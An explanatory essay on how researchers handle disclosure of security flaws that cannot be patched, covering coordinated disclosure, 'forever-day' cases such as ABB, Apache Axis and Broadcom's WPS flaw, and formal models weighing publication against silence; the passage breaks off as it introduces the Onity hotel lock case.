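# Disclosing vulnerabilities that cannot be patched

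## What disclosure normally relies on, and why some flaws cannot be patched

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in a system that lets someone break its security. Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling others about a flaw, usually the product's maker first and the public later. Its customs developed around the patch, a change the maker issues to remove the flaw from products already in use. Some flaws are unpatchable, meaning that they never get a patch, for technical or practical reasons. The weakness may be in the silicon of a chip, or the maker may have stopped supporting the product years ago. The finder then has to decide whom to tell, and how much, with no repair to wait for.

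### How researchers and makers usually handle a flaw

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has relayed reports of flaws between researchers and makers since 1988. Its *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) into six phases. First, someone discovers a flaw. The finder then reports it privately to the maker or, if the maker is hard to reach, to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The maker checks the report and decides how urgent it is. Next, the maker's engineers prepare and test a remedy, ideally a patch. The maker and finder then tell the public about the flaw and the remedy together, usually under a number from CVE, the public numbering system for known vulnerabilities. Finally, the people who run the affected products install the patch. Between the report and publication, a period called the embargo, everyone who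 knows of the flaw agrees to keep it secret.

Writing the new code is often quick. In an emergency, most makers lose their time to testing and delivery, according to *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026), which draws on the experience of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products. A bad update to a phone app does little harm, since users can install the next version from the app store. A bad update to the phone itself can "brick" it, leaving it unable to work or receive another update, so the owner has to send it back. Makers therefore release updates to a few users at a time and watch for problems.

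Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker or a coordinating body first and publishing after an agreed or fixed delay. Full disclosure means publishing all the details without waiting for the maker, sometimes with an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the flaw. Ruohonen and Timmers (2024) write in *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* that coordinated disclosure is today's standard practice. They trace full disclosure largely to a wish to deter makers from refusing to cooperate, and note the obvious drawback that nobody has had time to react.

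### What the patch does in this arrangement

An embargo normally ends when the patch is released. While the maker is still working on the patch, secrecy protects users, who could do little with the news. Once it is out, users need to know about it so they can install it. CERT/CC warns that announcing a problem with no specific remedy can leave attackers with the advantage until a remedy arrives.

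Since a maker could stall forever, many finders also set a deadline. From 2021, Project Zero gave makers 90 days to fix a flaw, plus 30 days for users to install the patch if the maker met the deadline. On November 13, 2026, it dropped the extra 30 days. Under the new policy, announced in *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), the team publishes 90 days after the report whether or not a patch exists. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Project Zero's running list of its reports, *Reporting Transparency*, shows a deadline of January 28, 2027, for a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on October 30, 2026.

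The hurry is due to AI. Language models help attackers find flaws and work out what a patch repaired, the latter so quickly that Silvanovich treats the delay between patch and exploit as roughly zero. The AI company Anthropic is cutting its own 90-day window to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cites a rising rate of rediscovery, which is when someone else independently finds the same flaw.

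A fixed deadline is meant to get a patch written, although publication comes either way. If the maker has no patch to release, the deadline produces publicity but no repair. Both organizations allow some flexibility in hard cases. Project Zero has made rare exceptions, including for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, and Silvanovich says it will continue to do so. Anthropic will negotiate a schedule for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to a shared technical specification. Such extensions make sense when a remedy is on its way, but otherwise they only postpone the decision.

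A flaw can also be mitigated, which means making it harder to use or less harmful without removing it. Silvanovich gives the example of a 2019 flaw in Apple's FaceTime that let callers eavesdrop. Apple protected users before a patch was ready by switching off group calls remotely. A mitigation can serve much of the same purpose as a patch in the disclosure process, because it also gives people something to do on the day of publication. However, a maker can switch off a feature remotely only if it still runs the service and the product still connects to it.

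### "Forever-days"

The best-known name for a flaw that never gets patched comes from factory equipment. Early in 2012, the researchers Terry McCorkle and Billy Rios found a flaw in WebWare Server, a program from the engineering company ABB that gathers data from industrial robots and handles their backups. Parts of the program did not check their input properly, so an attacker could send enough data to overflow the memory set aside for it and possibly run their own code. ABB investigated and found the same components in several of its other products.

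ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, published an advisory on April 4. According to *ICS-CERT Publishes ABB Advisory* (2012), a blog post of the same day, the two had presumably reported the flaw through coordinated disclosure. If so, the process was normal until a patch should have appeared. The products were "legacy products nearing the end of their life cycle", and ABB did not intend to patch them. According to the advisory, archived by the US cybersecurity agency CISA as *ABB Multiple Components Buffer Overflow (UPDATE)*, an attacker could exploit the flaw remotely and would need only medium skill to write the exploit, though ICS-CERT knew of no existing exploit. ICS-CERT advised owners to keep control equipment off the internet, put it behind firewalls and separate it from the office network.

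A "forever day" is a publicly known flaw that the maker will never fix. The phrase plays on "zero day", a flaw that attackers use before the maker has issued a patch. According to Loney, writing on the website of the software company Sonatype, the technology site Ars Technica reported on April 9, 2012 that researchers had begun to use the term. Boing Boing (2012) brought it to a wider public the next day.

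ABB was still in business and could presumably have written a patch, but the product had reached its end of support, the date after which a maker no longer promises security patches, and ABB made no exception. "Cannot be patched" quite often means that somebody has decided the patch is not worth its cost. For the factory owner, the result is much the same as if a patch were impossible. The difference matters to the finder, because pressure can change a decision but not a flaw in silicon.

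### Five reasons why a flaw stays

1. The flaw is part of the hardware. A chip's boot ROM, for instance, holds the first code that the chip runs, written at manufacture and unchangeable afterwards. When a researcher published checkm8, an exploit for the boot ROM of many iPhones, Apple could correct the chips it had yet to make but not the ones in people's pockets. Cheaper connected devices can be nearly as rigid. For some of them, CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* notes, a repair may mean physically replacing the device, which nobody can expect to happen quickly, if at all.

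2. The flaw belongs to a design or protocol that many products share. Every maker may have followed the specification faithfully, and one maker who departs from it may find that its products no longer work with the others. Sometimes there is no specification to amend either. CERT/CC once issued a notice about classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, trained by gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks. All of them can be fooled by inputs that an attacker has altered for the purpose. Whom should a coordinator call about that? The inventors of gradient descent do not run the affected systems, and nobody has a list of the developers who do.

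3. The maker has stopped supporting the product, or has vanished. Apache Axis 1 is an old piece of software that lets programs exchange messages over a network. It builds whatever software object an incoming error message names before checking that the object is of a permitted type, and it does so before the sender has logged in. In November 2026 attackers were using this flaw, and Delgado (2026), in *Apache Axis 1 Flaw Hits KEV*, reported that Axis 1 had reached the end of its life and would get no fix.

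4. A fix exists but does not reach the device. The company that makes a phone's chipset may correct a driver, the software that operates the chip, months before the phone's maker builds the correction into an update. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, named this delay the "upstream patch gap". A patch that one company hands to another protects no one until users install it. If the phone's maker has stopped issuing updates, the gap never closes, and the chipset company can truthfully say that it fixed the flaw.

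5. Copies are in the hands of people whom nobody controls. Other makers built Axis 1 into their own products, among them Confluence Data Center, a program in which companies keep shared documents. Its maker, Atlassian, released a corrected version, as reported in FORSMILE's *【緊急】Apache Axis 1.x CVE-2026-90436* (2026). A company that long ago copied Axis into a program of its own has no Atlassian to turn to, and may not remember that the copy is there. The published weights of an AI model raise the same difficulty, since the developer cannot alter a copy on someone else's machine.

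One flaw can fall under several of these headings, and can be patchable in one place and unpatchable in another. Both are true of the Axis flaw. Confluence was updated, but other copies of Axis will stay as they are, so someone who checked only whether Apache would fix Axis, or only Confluence, would have missed part of the situation.

### What publication can still do

Without a patch, publication has to be useful in other ways, most directly by letting owners isolate or replace the equipment. ICS-CERT gave ABB's customers advice of this kind. Similarly, Confluence users who could not update at once were advised that they could switch off the feature that relied on Axis. CISA keeps a catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and it accepts only those with clear guidance on what to do. Ruohonen and Timmers explain that a temporary workaround is enough. CISA added the Axis flaw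 on November 18, five days after the security company Rapid7 detected an attack on a customer's Confluence server.

It is unclear how many owners act on such advice. In 2012, McCorkle told Ars Technica that the big question was how many of ABB's clients were set up to do anything with an advisory. Replacing a product is harder still. In 2004, CERT/CC responded to a flaw in the most popular web browser by suggesting that people use a different one, and the advice caused controversy even though a browser costs nothing. CERT/CC invites its readers to imagine the same advice about a phone, a car or a bank.

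Publication also informs buyers, including those deciding how long to keep what they have. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells organizations to list all their hardware and software, track the dates on which support ends, and plan replacements early, using temporary protections only when they must. The person who keeps that list can cite a published flaw when requesting money for a replacement. A buyer choosing between two new controllers can also use the information if the advisory names the seller.

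Disclosure also puts pressure on makers and lawmakers. Makers who are hard to reach often become easier to reach after a flaw or two in their products is published without their involvement, according to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. This is an impression from CERT/CC's long experience as a coordinator, not a count. Publication can also prompt a response from makers whom nobody knew to contact because they hadn't said that their products contained the flawed component. Project Basecamp's researchers pressed harder by releasing working attack tools for industrial controllers. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, as Ruohonen and Timmers describe it, requires makers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and to ensure that those products can receive security updates. Under such a rule, publishing a flaw may help determine whether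 a product can stay on sale, because a secret flaw is hard to call a known one.

Finally, publication can teach designers. In CERT/CC's experience, makers of connected devices tend to badly underestimate how hostile the world is to their products, and CERT/CC expects exposure to attack to correct them over time. A detailed account of a flaw in last year's chip is a less harmful way for them to learn, but it doesn't help the people who own that chip.

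### What publication can do for attackers

Attackers can learn from an advisory which product to look at and roughly where, which saves them the labor of finding the flaw. A researcher at the security company Forescout told SecurityWeek that criminals can buy industrial devices second-hand on eBay and take them apart just as researchers do. The labor this takes depends on the product. Forescout's team needed between one day and two weeks to learn enough to attack the simplest protocols, and about six person-months for more complicated product families. On those figures, a published description saves a competent attacker at most two weeks on a simple device, but could save half a year of one person's work on a complicated one.

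Publishing a working exploit adds further risk because it lets people who could not have written one carry out attacks. It also saves skilled attackers the work of turning a description into reliable code. The amount of detail published therefore matters, as well as the decision to publish. An advisory can name the affected products and the protective steps without including the code, although a skilled attacker may work out the rest.

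These cases differ from ordinary disclosure mainly in how long the information stays useful to attackers. Once a vendor releases a patch, the number of vulnerable machines falls as owners install it, and an exploit loses value week by week. Without a patch, the number falls only as owners isolate or scrap their equipment, and a factory robot can outlast several generations of office computers. This long service life also weakens the case for secrecy, because the flaw would have to stay secret for as long as the equipment is in service, and rediscovery is becoming more common.

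## Finding out whether anyone can still fix the flaw

A finder who has heard that a flaw cannot be patched should check whether that is true. The maker usually knows best, but a maker that doesn't want to pay for a patch has a reason to call one impossible. A maker can also call a flaw fixed when it has changed only its own copy of the code.

### Six checks, in order

1. Where does the fault sit? It may be in a program, in firmware (the software built into a device), in a chip, or in a specification that many products follow. The company that wrote the faulty part is often not the one whose name is on the box.

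2. Can anyone change that layer after sale? Firmware usually sits in rewritable memory. A boot ROM does not, and the most anyone can do about a fault there is to work around it in software that runs later.

3. Who holds the signing keys? Many devices install an update only if it carries a digital signature, which takes a secret key to produce. This stops attackers from installing firmware of their own, but it also stops everyone else who might want to repair the device. If the maker has closed and nobody can find the key, even a finished patch may be useless.

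4. Does the maker still issue fixes for this version? The end-of-support date is a clue, but makers do not always stop on that date.

5. Would a fix reach the devices already in use? The upstream patch gap may delay it or stop it altogether.

6. Could a third party supply a fix? Volunteers, security companies and other users of the same code sometimes do.

Checking in this order saves work, because if nobody can change the faulty layer, the later checks hardly matter and the finder can turn to mitigation and replacement.

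### What makers do after support ends

Many makers publish end-of-support dates, but looking one up may not settle the fourth check. Two attempts to find out what happens after that date gave nearly opposite results.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *A Measurement Study on the (In)security of End-of-Life (EoL) Embedded Devices*, listed 894 models of routers, cameras and other small devices that D-Link, TP-Link and Netgear no longer supported. Every week from June 2020 to May 2021, they searched for these models with ZoomEye, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and checked whether the addresses it returned responded. The last search found about 2.2 million devices. The weekly number hardly changed, apart from a jump when the team added more models.

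The team looked for flaws only in D-Link's 433 unsupported models. They found 294 flaws in public databases and collections of exploits, affecting 112 of the models. They then compared firmware D-Link released before and after support ended to work out what the later versions repaired, and searched other models' firmware for the same unrepaired code. This added 13 models, bringing the total to 125, or 29%. They could unpack firmware for only 149 of the models, so the true share may well be higher.

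D-Link had patched some unsupported models, but haphazardly. Wang and colleagues took six flaws that D-Link had patched in at least one such model and counted the vulnerable models for each flaw. The total was 97, which seems to include some models more than once. They found that 28 had a successful patch, 17 had a patch that attackers could get around, and 52 had none. Because the team chose flaws for which D-Link had written a patch, the success rate for all its flaws was presumably lower.

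Only 16 of the 97 appeared as affected products in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalog of known flaws. Two hardware revisions of D-Link's DIR-815 router had the same flaw. D-Link patched revision A, the only one the database listed. An owner of revision B who looked up the flaw would have found no warning about that revision and no patch for it.

Five years later, Bissett (2026) set out in *The Backport Myth* to catalog unpatchable flaws for endoflife.ai, a website that tracks end-of-support dates. Bissett compared CISA's catalog of exploited flaws with the site's dates for more than 500 products and found 624 candidate pairs, each made up of an exploited flaw and an expired version it might affect. Bissett then checked about 98 of the most plausible pairs by hand. To stay on the list, a pair had to meet four conditions: CISA listed the flaw as exploited, the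 maker's own advisory named the version as affected, the version was past its end-of-support date, and the maker had fixed only supported versions. About 88% of the pairs failed.

Most often, a pair failed because the maker had patched the expired version anyway. Apache, for example, fixed a notorious 2023 flaw in every expired line of ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs. Other pairs failed for less comforting reasons. Microsoft still patches Exchange 2016 and 2019, its older mail servers, but only for customers who pay for extended support. Adobe's advisories for ColdFusion, a tool for building websites, never list expired versions, so Bissett rejected those pairs because he could not tell whether the expired versions were affected. The 88% is therefore not the share of expired versions that got a free patch.

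The website also has a commercial interest. It invites companies facing an end-of-support date to ask for extended-support options and prices, though it says vendors do not pay for placement. It also offers to license its data for other companies' products. Alarming results would seem to suit such a business better than reassuring ones, so the finding is slightly more credible. But a checked list of truly unpatchable cases is worth more if they are few and hard to identify, so the business could also benefit from this finding.

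Both results can be true because the samples differ so much. Wang and colleagues studied cheap equipment from one maker, while Bissett's examples are mostly business software, whose makers have customers to keep. Bissett also began with flaws that attackers were already using, which are the most likely to embarrass a maker into releasing a fix. The two studies counted differently too. Wang and colleagues kept counting the unpatched D-Link models after one model was patched, whereas Bissett removed a pair if any fix reached an expired version.

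The D-Link figures weakly suggest the same pattern. D-Link had successfully patched 11 of the 16 vulnerable models named in the US database, but only 17 of the 81 that were missing from it. Publicity may have prompted the patches, or D-Link may have reported the models it meant to fix.

A maker that has patched old versions before may also not do so again. Apache declined to fix the old ActiveMQ lines when another flaw came up in 2026. PaperCut, whose software manages office printers, patched versions 20 to 22 in March 2024, but in September 2026 it told everyone with a version older than 24 to upgrade. The PaperCut case is on *Exploited & Unpatchable*, a list that grew out of Bissett's check and had 23 entries on September 4, 2026. Even these entries are only forecasts that no patch will come, and the site deletes an entry if the maker later decides to fix the flaw. The best evidence is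 a written refusal that names the version, such as the words "No Patch Planned" in an advisory for VMware's ESXi 7.0.

### WPSplinter: fixed at the source, open in the home

On October 16, 2026, the Belgian researcher Quentin Kaiser described a flaw in the chip company Broadcom's code for Wi-Fi Protected Setup (WPS), a feature that lets people connect a device to a router without typing the password. When the code reassembles setup messages that arrive in fragments, it does not properly check their size, so an attacker can overflow the router's memory and run code there. The attacker must be within radio range but does not need the password. In *One Parser, Two Bugs, Many Routers*, Kaiser (2026) reports exploiting the flaw on routers from three of Belgium's four main internet providers. On one router, the exploit read the Wi-Fi password from memory and sent it back over the air.

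Kaiser reported the flaw to Broadcom in July. Broadcom replied that a patch was available and that makers of affected routers should contact it. According to TechSpot's *Millions of routers can be hijacked over Wi-Fi* (2026), the company said it had known of the flaw since 2018 and had since replaced the old code. Kaiser calls the 2018 patch incomplete and says Broadcom then advised router makers to switch to hostapd, an open-source program that does the same job. On October 15, the day before the talk, none of the affected Belgian models had a patch. Kaiser estimates, with medium confidence, that Belgium has about 1.5 million such routers.

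Whether anyone can still fix the flaw depends on the chip. Routers with the newer chips run Linux, and their makers could still switch to hostapd. The older chips run eCos, a small operating system for embedded devices, and Kaiser calls the flaw a definite forever-day on these chips. The flaw is in software rather than in the chip itself, so Broadcom could presumably finish the patch it left incomplete, but it considers the code obsolete and outside its support period.

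Any fix also has to pass through several companies. Broadcom supplies code to the router's maker, the maker builds it into firmware, and the internet provider normally sends the firmware to its customers. Kaiser listened to Wi-Fi networks in Paris to see which routers still used the old code, and *Faille WiFi WPS Bbox* (Stéphane, 2026) tabulates the results. Orange's Livebox 5 and SFR's Box Plus were uncorrected, while Bouygues Telecom's Wi-Fi 7 router and some other Orange equipment were corrected. Stéphane warns that a model can come in several variants, so the survey cannot show whether all of a provider's routers are corrected.

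This also does not show that anyone repaired a router in a customer's home. Some of the corrected models are newer ones, such as the Livebox 6, and may have left the factory with the replacement code. The Livebox 5 is the more telling case. Orange launched it in 2019, a year after Broadcom says it replaced the faulty code.

Broadcom had apparently sent router makers a notice through its customer portal, but it would not show Kaiser a copy and refused to assign the flaw a CVE number. Kaiser took the case to CERT/CC, which closed it the same day. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Broadcom Wi-Fi Flaw Lets Attackers in Range Run Code as Root* (2026), Broadcom has the authority to number flaws in its own products. Kaiser thinks the missing number is probably why so many makers never patched. That is plausible, since many companies track flaws by number, but the makers may also have read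 the notice and decided the change was too much work.

Kaiser could not notify every downstream company either. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Un pirate peut prendre le contrôle de votre Livebox ou box SFR*, notes that neither Orange's French business nor SFR appears in Kaiser's published timeline, so it is unclear whether they were warned. Kaiser also released a detection script so that others could help find affected models.

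Changing the Wi-Fi password does not help owners, and turning off WPS may not disable the faulty code. TechSpot suggests that owners switch off the provider's Wi-Fi and connect their own up-to-date router. They can do this without help from Broadcom, the original router's maker or the provider, but they have to pay for the new router.

### When someone else writes the patch

Volunteers write replacement firmware for many home routers. The best-known project, OpenWrt, can keep a router updated long after its maker stops supporting it, provided that the router accepts firmware without the maker's signature and the volunteers have drivers for its chips. But volunteers who build on a maker's code can also inherit the original flaw if they don't know to look for it. Kaiser dates the WPS code to at least 2010 by pointing to a copy in a repository for Merlin, a community firmware for Asus routers.

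Some security companies sell patches for other companies' products. ACROS Security's 0patch service, for instance, corrects flaws in versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supports. It changes the running program in memory and leaves the signed files on disk alone, so ACROS doesn't need Microsoft's signing key. But the owner must first install ACROS's software, and few routers or industrial controllers would allow that.

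With open-source software, anyone can start a maintained fork, a copy of the code that other people continue to repair. In 2015, Apache ended support for version 1 of Log4j, a widely used program for recording what other software does. In 2022, Log4j's original author, Ceki Gülcü, released a fork called reload4j that fixed several known flaws and could replace the old version with little effort. A fork satisfies the fourth check but not the fifth, because companies may have forgotten about their old copies of Log4j, as with Axis.

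The CVE system tags a flaw "unsupported when assigned" if the maker had already ended support for the product when the flaw received its number. One example is CVE-2024-3273, a flaw in D-Link network storage drives that attackers exploited in 2024. The tag is a useful warning not to count on the maker, but it reflects only the day the number was assigned. It is missing from flaws numbered before support ended, and the maker or a third party may still patch a tagged flaw. Broadcom's account of its old WPS code seems to fit the tag, but that flaw has no CVE number and so cannot carry it.

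### Two ways to get it wrong

Calling a fixable flaw unfixable may cause owners to miss a patch. Microsoft's SharePoint 2016 and 2019 reached the end of support on July 14, 2026, and received security fixes that same day. An administrator who had already assumed no more fixes would come could have left the last ones uninstalled. The mistake also takes pressure off makers. If Kaiser had described WPSplinter as a forever-day on every chip, the makers of the Linux-based routers would have had an excuse not to fix it. A finder who wrongly expects no patch may also see no point in an embargo and publish while a willing maker is still working on a fix.

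The opposite mistake is to wait for a fix that will never arrive. In 2020, researchers found five new flaws in D-Link's DSL-2640B, a home router whose support had ended in 2013. D-Link said it would not fix them. Attackers had already used routers of this model to redirect their owners' web traffic, and Wang and colleagues found about 126,000 still online.

Finders can lose time in the same way. Kaiser refused to extend the 90-day deadline because makers and providers had abused earlier extensions, sometimes delivering only a partial mitigation after nine months or more. Kaiser had found the flaw in less than a week with AI tools, and an attacker could do the same during an extension. A finder can guard against both mistakes by asking the maker, early and in writing, whether it will patch this version on this hardware, and by what date. If the maker refuses, the finder can report this in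 the advisory so owners know to plan a replacement.

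## Weighing publication against silence

When no patch is coming, publishing a vulnerability alerts owners and attackers at the same time. Silence protects owners only until someone else finds the flaw. Researchers have built several formal models of this choice, but nearly all of them assume a patch at some point.

### Whom the information helps

Computer experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004) compared the two proverbs in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* and asked how disclosure could both help and harm security. The paper itself, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), answers that the effect depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Disclosure is better for open-source software because attackers learn little that they could not have read in the code, and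 many volunteers can offer repairs. In a war, secrecy is better because the enemy would learn a great deal from a published plan of the defenses and few outsiders could improve them.

Secrecy works best against a first attack. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first soldier, but the others will walk around it. How long a secret stays useful depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, whether they tell one another, and whether defenders can change the defense between attempts. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends, 2004) pointed out that Swire ranks these factors as high or low without numbers.

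By these standards, secrets about mass-market products do not last, because an attacker can buy a router and attack it a thousand times at home, unnoticed. If the flaw is unpatchable, defenders cannot change the defense, and volunteers who would otherwise repair open-source code cannot help. Defenders are left with whatever owners can do for themselves.

Swire also argued that computer security and physical security do not differ in any necessary way. Aitel, of the security company Immunity, objected that people know whether someone stole their chair today but not whether someone hacked their computer. The objection matters for anyone who plans to keep quiet until attacks begin, because the attacks may go on for years before the finder hears of one.

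### Three models that count on a patch

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether the first person to find a flaw should report it at all. If the finder reports it, the maker publishes the flaw and the patch together, and attackers break into machines whose owners have not installed the patch. Call the cost of those break-ins C_pub. If the finder says nothing, there is a probability p that attackers find the flaw independently. They then use it privately, at a cost of C_priv, until someone notices and the public phase begins after all. Reporting lowers the expected cost only if

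p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If private attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, for instance, p has to exceed 80%.

Rescorla used a US government index of flaws from May 2003 to look for evidence of p, the chance that someone else rediscovers a flaw. If researchers were using up a limited stock of flaws, discoveries should slow down as a program ages. Rescorla found no clear slowdown in any of four operating systems. Among flaws grouped by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed one. The supply might therefore be practically unlimited, in which case p is close to zero and reporting does more harm than good. Rescorla admitted that the data were poor and that p cannot really be zero, since people do rediscover flaws.

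Readers of a cryptography mailing list disputed the estimate of p. Thor Lancelot Simon told Rescorla that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. Arnold Reinhold, also answering Rescorla, suspected that organized criminals and hostile governments were already collecting flaws for later use.

Without a patch, most of Rescorla's argument gets stronger. C_pub rises because owners have no fix to install. Publication also does not reduce the number of flaws in the product. Delay becomes more valuable too. Rescorla counted a future break-in as somewhat less harmful than one today, using the discount rates of 3% to 12% a year that economists apply to money. The benefit of delay is more concrete with aging equipment, since a scrapped device cannot be broken into. However, private attacks can also last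 much longer because discovering them no longer leads to a patch, and this favors publication.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) treats disclosure as a way to make vendors release patches sooner. In its model, a public body sets a protected period before publication, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. The vendor typically takes longer than is best for society, so the public body shortens the period. Disclosure cannot serve this purpose when no patch is possible.

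Their model is still useful when extended to cases where some users can protect themselves with a workaround. Early publication then does less harm, and the public body can threaten it more freely. But total harm can still rise, because publication also exposes users who cannot apply the workaround. When a flaw cannot be patched, the main question left is how to weigh the interests of these two groups.

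In *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?* (2021), Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring consider the order of six events: the maker learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, owners deploy the fix, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and attacks occur. Some orders are impossible, since nobody can deploy a fix that isn't ready. They count 70 possible orders and name 12 pairs of events where one should come before the other, such as deploying a fix before the first attack. They then compare how often each pair occurs in the desired order in real cases with how often it would by chance.

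If "fix ready" and "fix deployed" never happen, the same rules leave 12 possible orders and six desirable pairs. In the best order, the maker learns first, then the public, and a public exploit and attacks come last. A finder can arrange the first two events but can only hope to delay the others. The scheme also assumes that every event eventually happens, whereas a finder who stays silent is betting that some never will.

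### A simple model of exposure

In the earlier models, the choice between publication and silence depends mainly on how soon attackers would find the flaw anyway and how many owners would protect themselves if they knew about it. A small illustrative calculation shows how these two quantities trade off. It measures exposure, the average number of years that a device remains vulnerable while attackers know of the flaw.

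Suppose that the device will stay in use for T years and that nobody else knows of the flaw yet. Under silence, attackers rediscover it at a constant yearly rate r, so the chance that they know it by time t is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding up this chance over T years gives

exposure under silence = T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r

Under publication, attackers know from the first day. A share m of owners will eventually isolate, replace or otherwise protect their devices, and they do so at a yearly rate u. The rest never act. This gives

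exposure under publication = (1 − m)T + m(1 − e^(−uT))/u

For a device with ten years left and u set at 1, the owners who act take a year on average. If r is 0.06, silence leads to 2.48 years of exposure. If 60% of owners eventually act, publication leads to 4.6 years, nearly all of it borne by the 40% who do nothing, so silence is better. If r is 0.5, exposure under silence rises to 8.01 years and publication is clearly better.

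The value of m at which publication and silence are equally bad falls from about 84% to 22% as r rises from 0.06 to 0.5. Faster action by owners makes little difference over ten years. Even if 60% of owners acted on the first day, publication would still cause four years of exposure. Reaching more owners therefore helps more than reaching the same owners sooner. Experiments in notifying owners directly have had only modest success, which is a reason not to assume a high m.

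### How often others find the same flaw

The best-known estimates of rediscovery come from two 2017 studies, which disagree. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits spanning 14 years from a private group of researchers they call BUSBY, which had kept most of the underlying flaws to itself. They checked how many of the flaws became public through somebody else. The share was 0.87% of the stockpile in a typical 90 days, 5.76% in a typical year, and about 40% over the full 14 years.

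Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found that two or more parties had separately reported 340 of 2,679 serious flaws, or 12.7%, to the same maker. The share was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

Part of the difference comes from who was looking for the flaws. Many researchers examine Chrome and Android, many hoping for rewards, and Herr and colleagues also counted discoveries by Google's own staff and automated tools. A skilled team had selected BUSBY's flaws for use in attacks, and most were in closed-source products. More people also find the easy flaws. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programs, told Herr and colleagues that it received duplicates for 16.9% of its most severe flaws but 28.1% of those one grade lower.

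The studies also missed different things. Herr and colleagues could see duplicates only until the maker released a patch, because few people report a flaw that everyone knows about. Records can be incomplete even before then. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL within days of each other, but its developers credit only one. Ablon and Bogart could see a rediscovery only if it became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that critics of government stockpiles worry about a slightly different question. If a foreign intelligence agency had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, Ablon and Bogart would have counted the flaw as undiscovered.

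Even the BUSBY data support more than one rate. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public. At a constant rate, about 14% would become public each year, more than twice the 5.76% in their other calculation. Unlike the 6.9-year estimate, the lower figure includes exploits whose fate was uncertain and flaws that had disappeared when the maker rewrote the code, neither of which could count as a rediscovery.

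It also leaves out flaws in products that the maker no longer maintained, about 6% of the collection. Ablon and Bogart call these flaws "immortal" and excluded them because the method suits things that are expected to die, but a finder needs an estimate most for these flaws. Fewer researchers may look at an abandoned product, which would lower r, but its code no longer changes while the tools for searching it improve.

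The table puts the published figures into the model, again with ten years of remaining use and u at 1.

| Basis for the rate | r | Years of exposure under silence | Share of owners who must act for publication to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, typical year | 0.06 | 2.48 | 84% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 0.11 | 3.94 | 67% |
| Ablon and Bogart, 6.9-year life | 0.145 | 4.72 | 59% |
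| Herr and colleagues, Android | 0.25 | 6.33 | 41% |
| Assumed for comparison | 0.5 | 8.01 | 22% |

The rows for Chrome and Android use the share of duplicates as a constant yearly probability of rediscovery over a decade. This assumption favors publication because most duplicates arrived early. A flaw that nobody else has found after several months may be harder to find, and so less likely to be rediscovered in each later year.

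All these figures predate AI systems that can search code for flaws, and r has probably risen since. Anthropic's shorter disclosure windows and Kaiser's quick discovery of the WPS flaw with AI tools both suggest this, but neither gives a yearly rate for old routers or door locks. Even without a rate, the direction matters because AI makes it easier to search for new flaws. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* analyzes a game between software makers, users and a hacker, and finds that disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can do this search with little effort.

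### What the simple model leaves out

The model assumes that no attacker knows of the flaw when the finder discovers it. If attackers already know, silence protects nobody and publication helps every owner who acts on it. If the finder thinks there is a 50% chance that attackers already know, the break-even share halves, from 84% to 42% at r = 0.06.

A second assumption has a large effect in the opposite direction. The model treats a year of exposure to one private group as equal to a year of exposure to everyone. Rescorla expected fewer private attacks, since only some attackers know the secret and heavy use would reveal it. If a year of private exposure does a quarter as much harm, the break-even share rises from 22% to 89%, even at r = 0.5. The ratio of private to public harm can matter more than the dispute over rediscovery rates, and it depends heavily on the flaw. A spy agency might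 do great harm with a secret flaw in a power station's controllers, while a secret way into hotel rooms does most of its harm when ordinary thieves learn it.

The finder can also publish a warning without the method. Owners can then start to act, while attackers still have to work out the details. In the earlier example, with r at 0.06 and 60% of owners acting, such a warning is better than silence as long as it raises r to no more than about 0.22. It is hard to predict whether r will stay below that. Experienced exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that a hint about which piece of code contains a bug can be enough for them to find it. Describing the flaw fully and holding back only the exploit delays attackers even less. BUSBY's median time from finding a flaw to finishing a working exploit was 22 days.

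Finally, the model counts only devices already in use. It leaves out any pressure that publication puts on makers and any improvement in future designs, a benefit that *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) lists. Rescorla set aside the idea that embarrassment makes vendors improve, finding no good data for it and some anecdotes against it.

### Two hotel locks

In July 2012 the programmer Cody Brocious showed at the Black Hat security conference how to open a common hotel lock made by Onity. Hotel staff programmed the lock through a small socket on its underside. A homemade device costing less than $50 could use the socket to read the code from the lock's memory and open the door. Brocious published the method and the software without telling Onity first, because he believed the company could not fix the flaw without changing the hardware in every lock.

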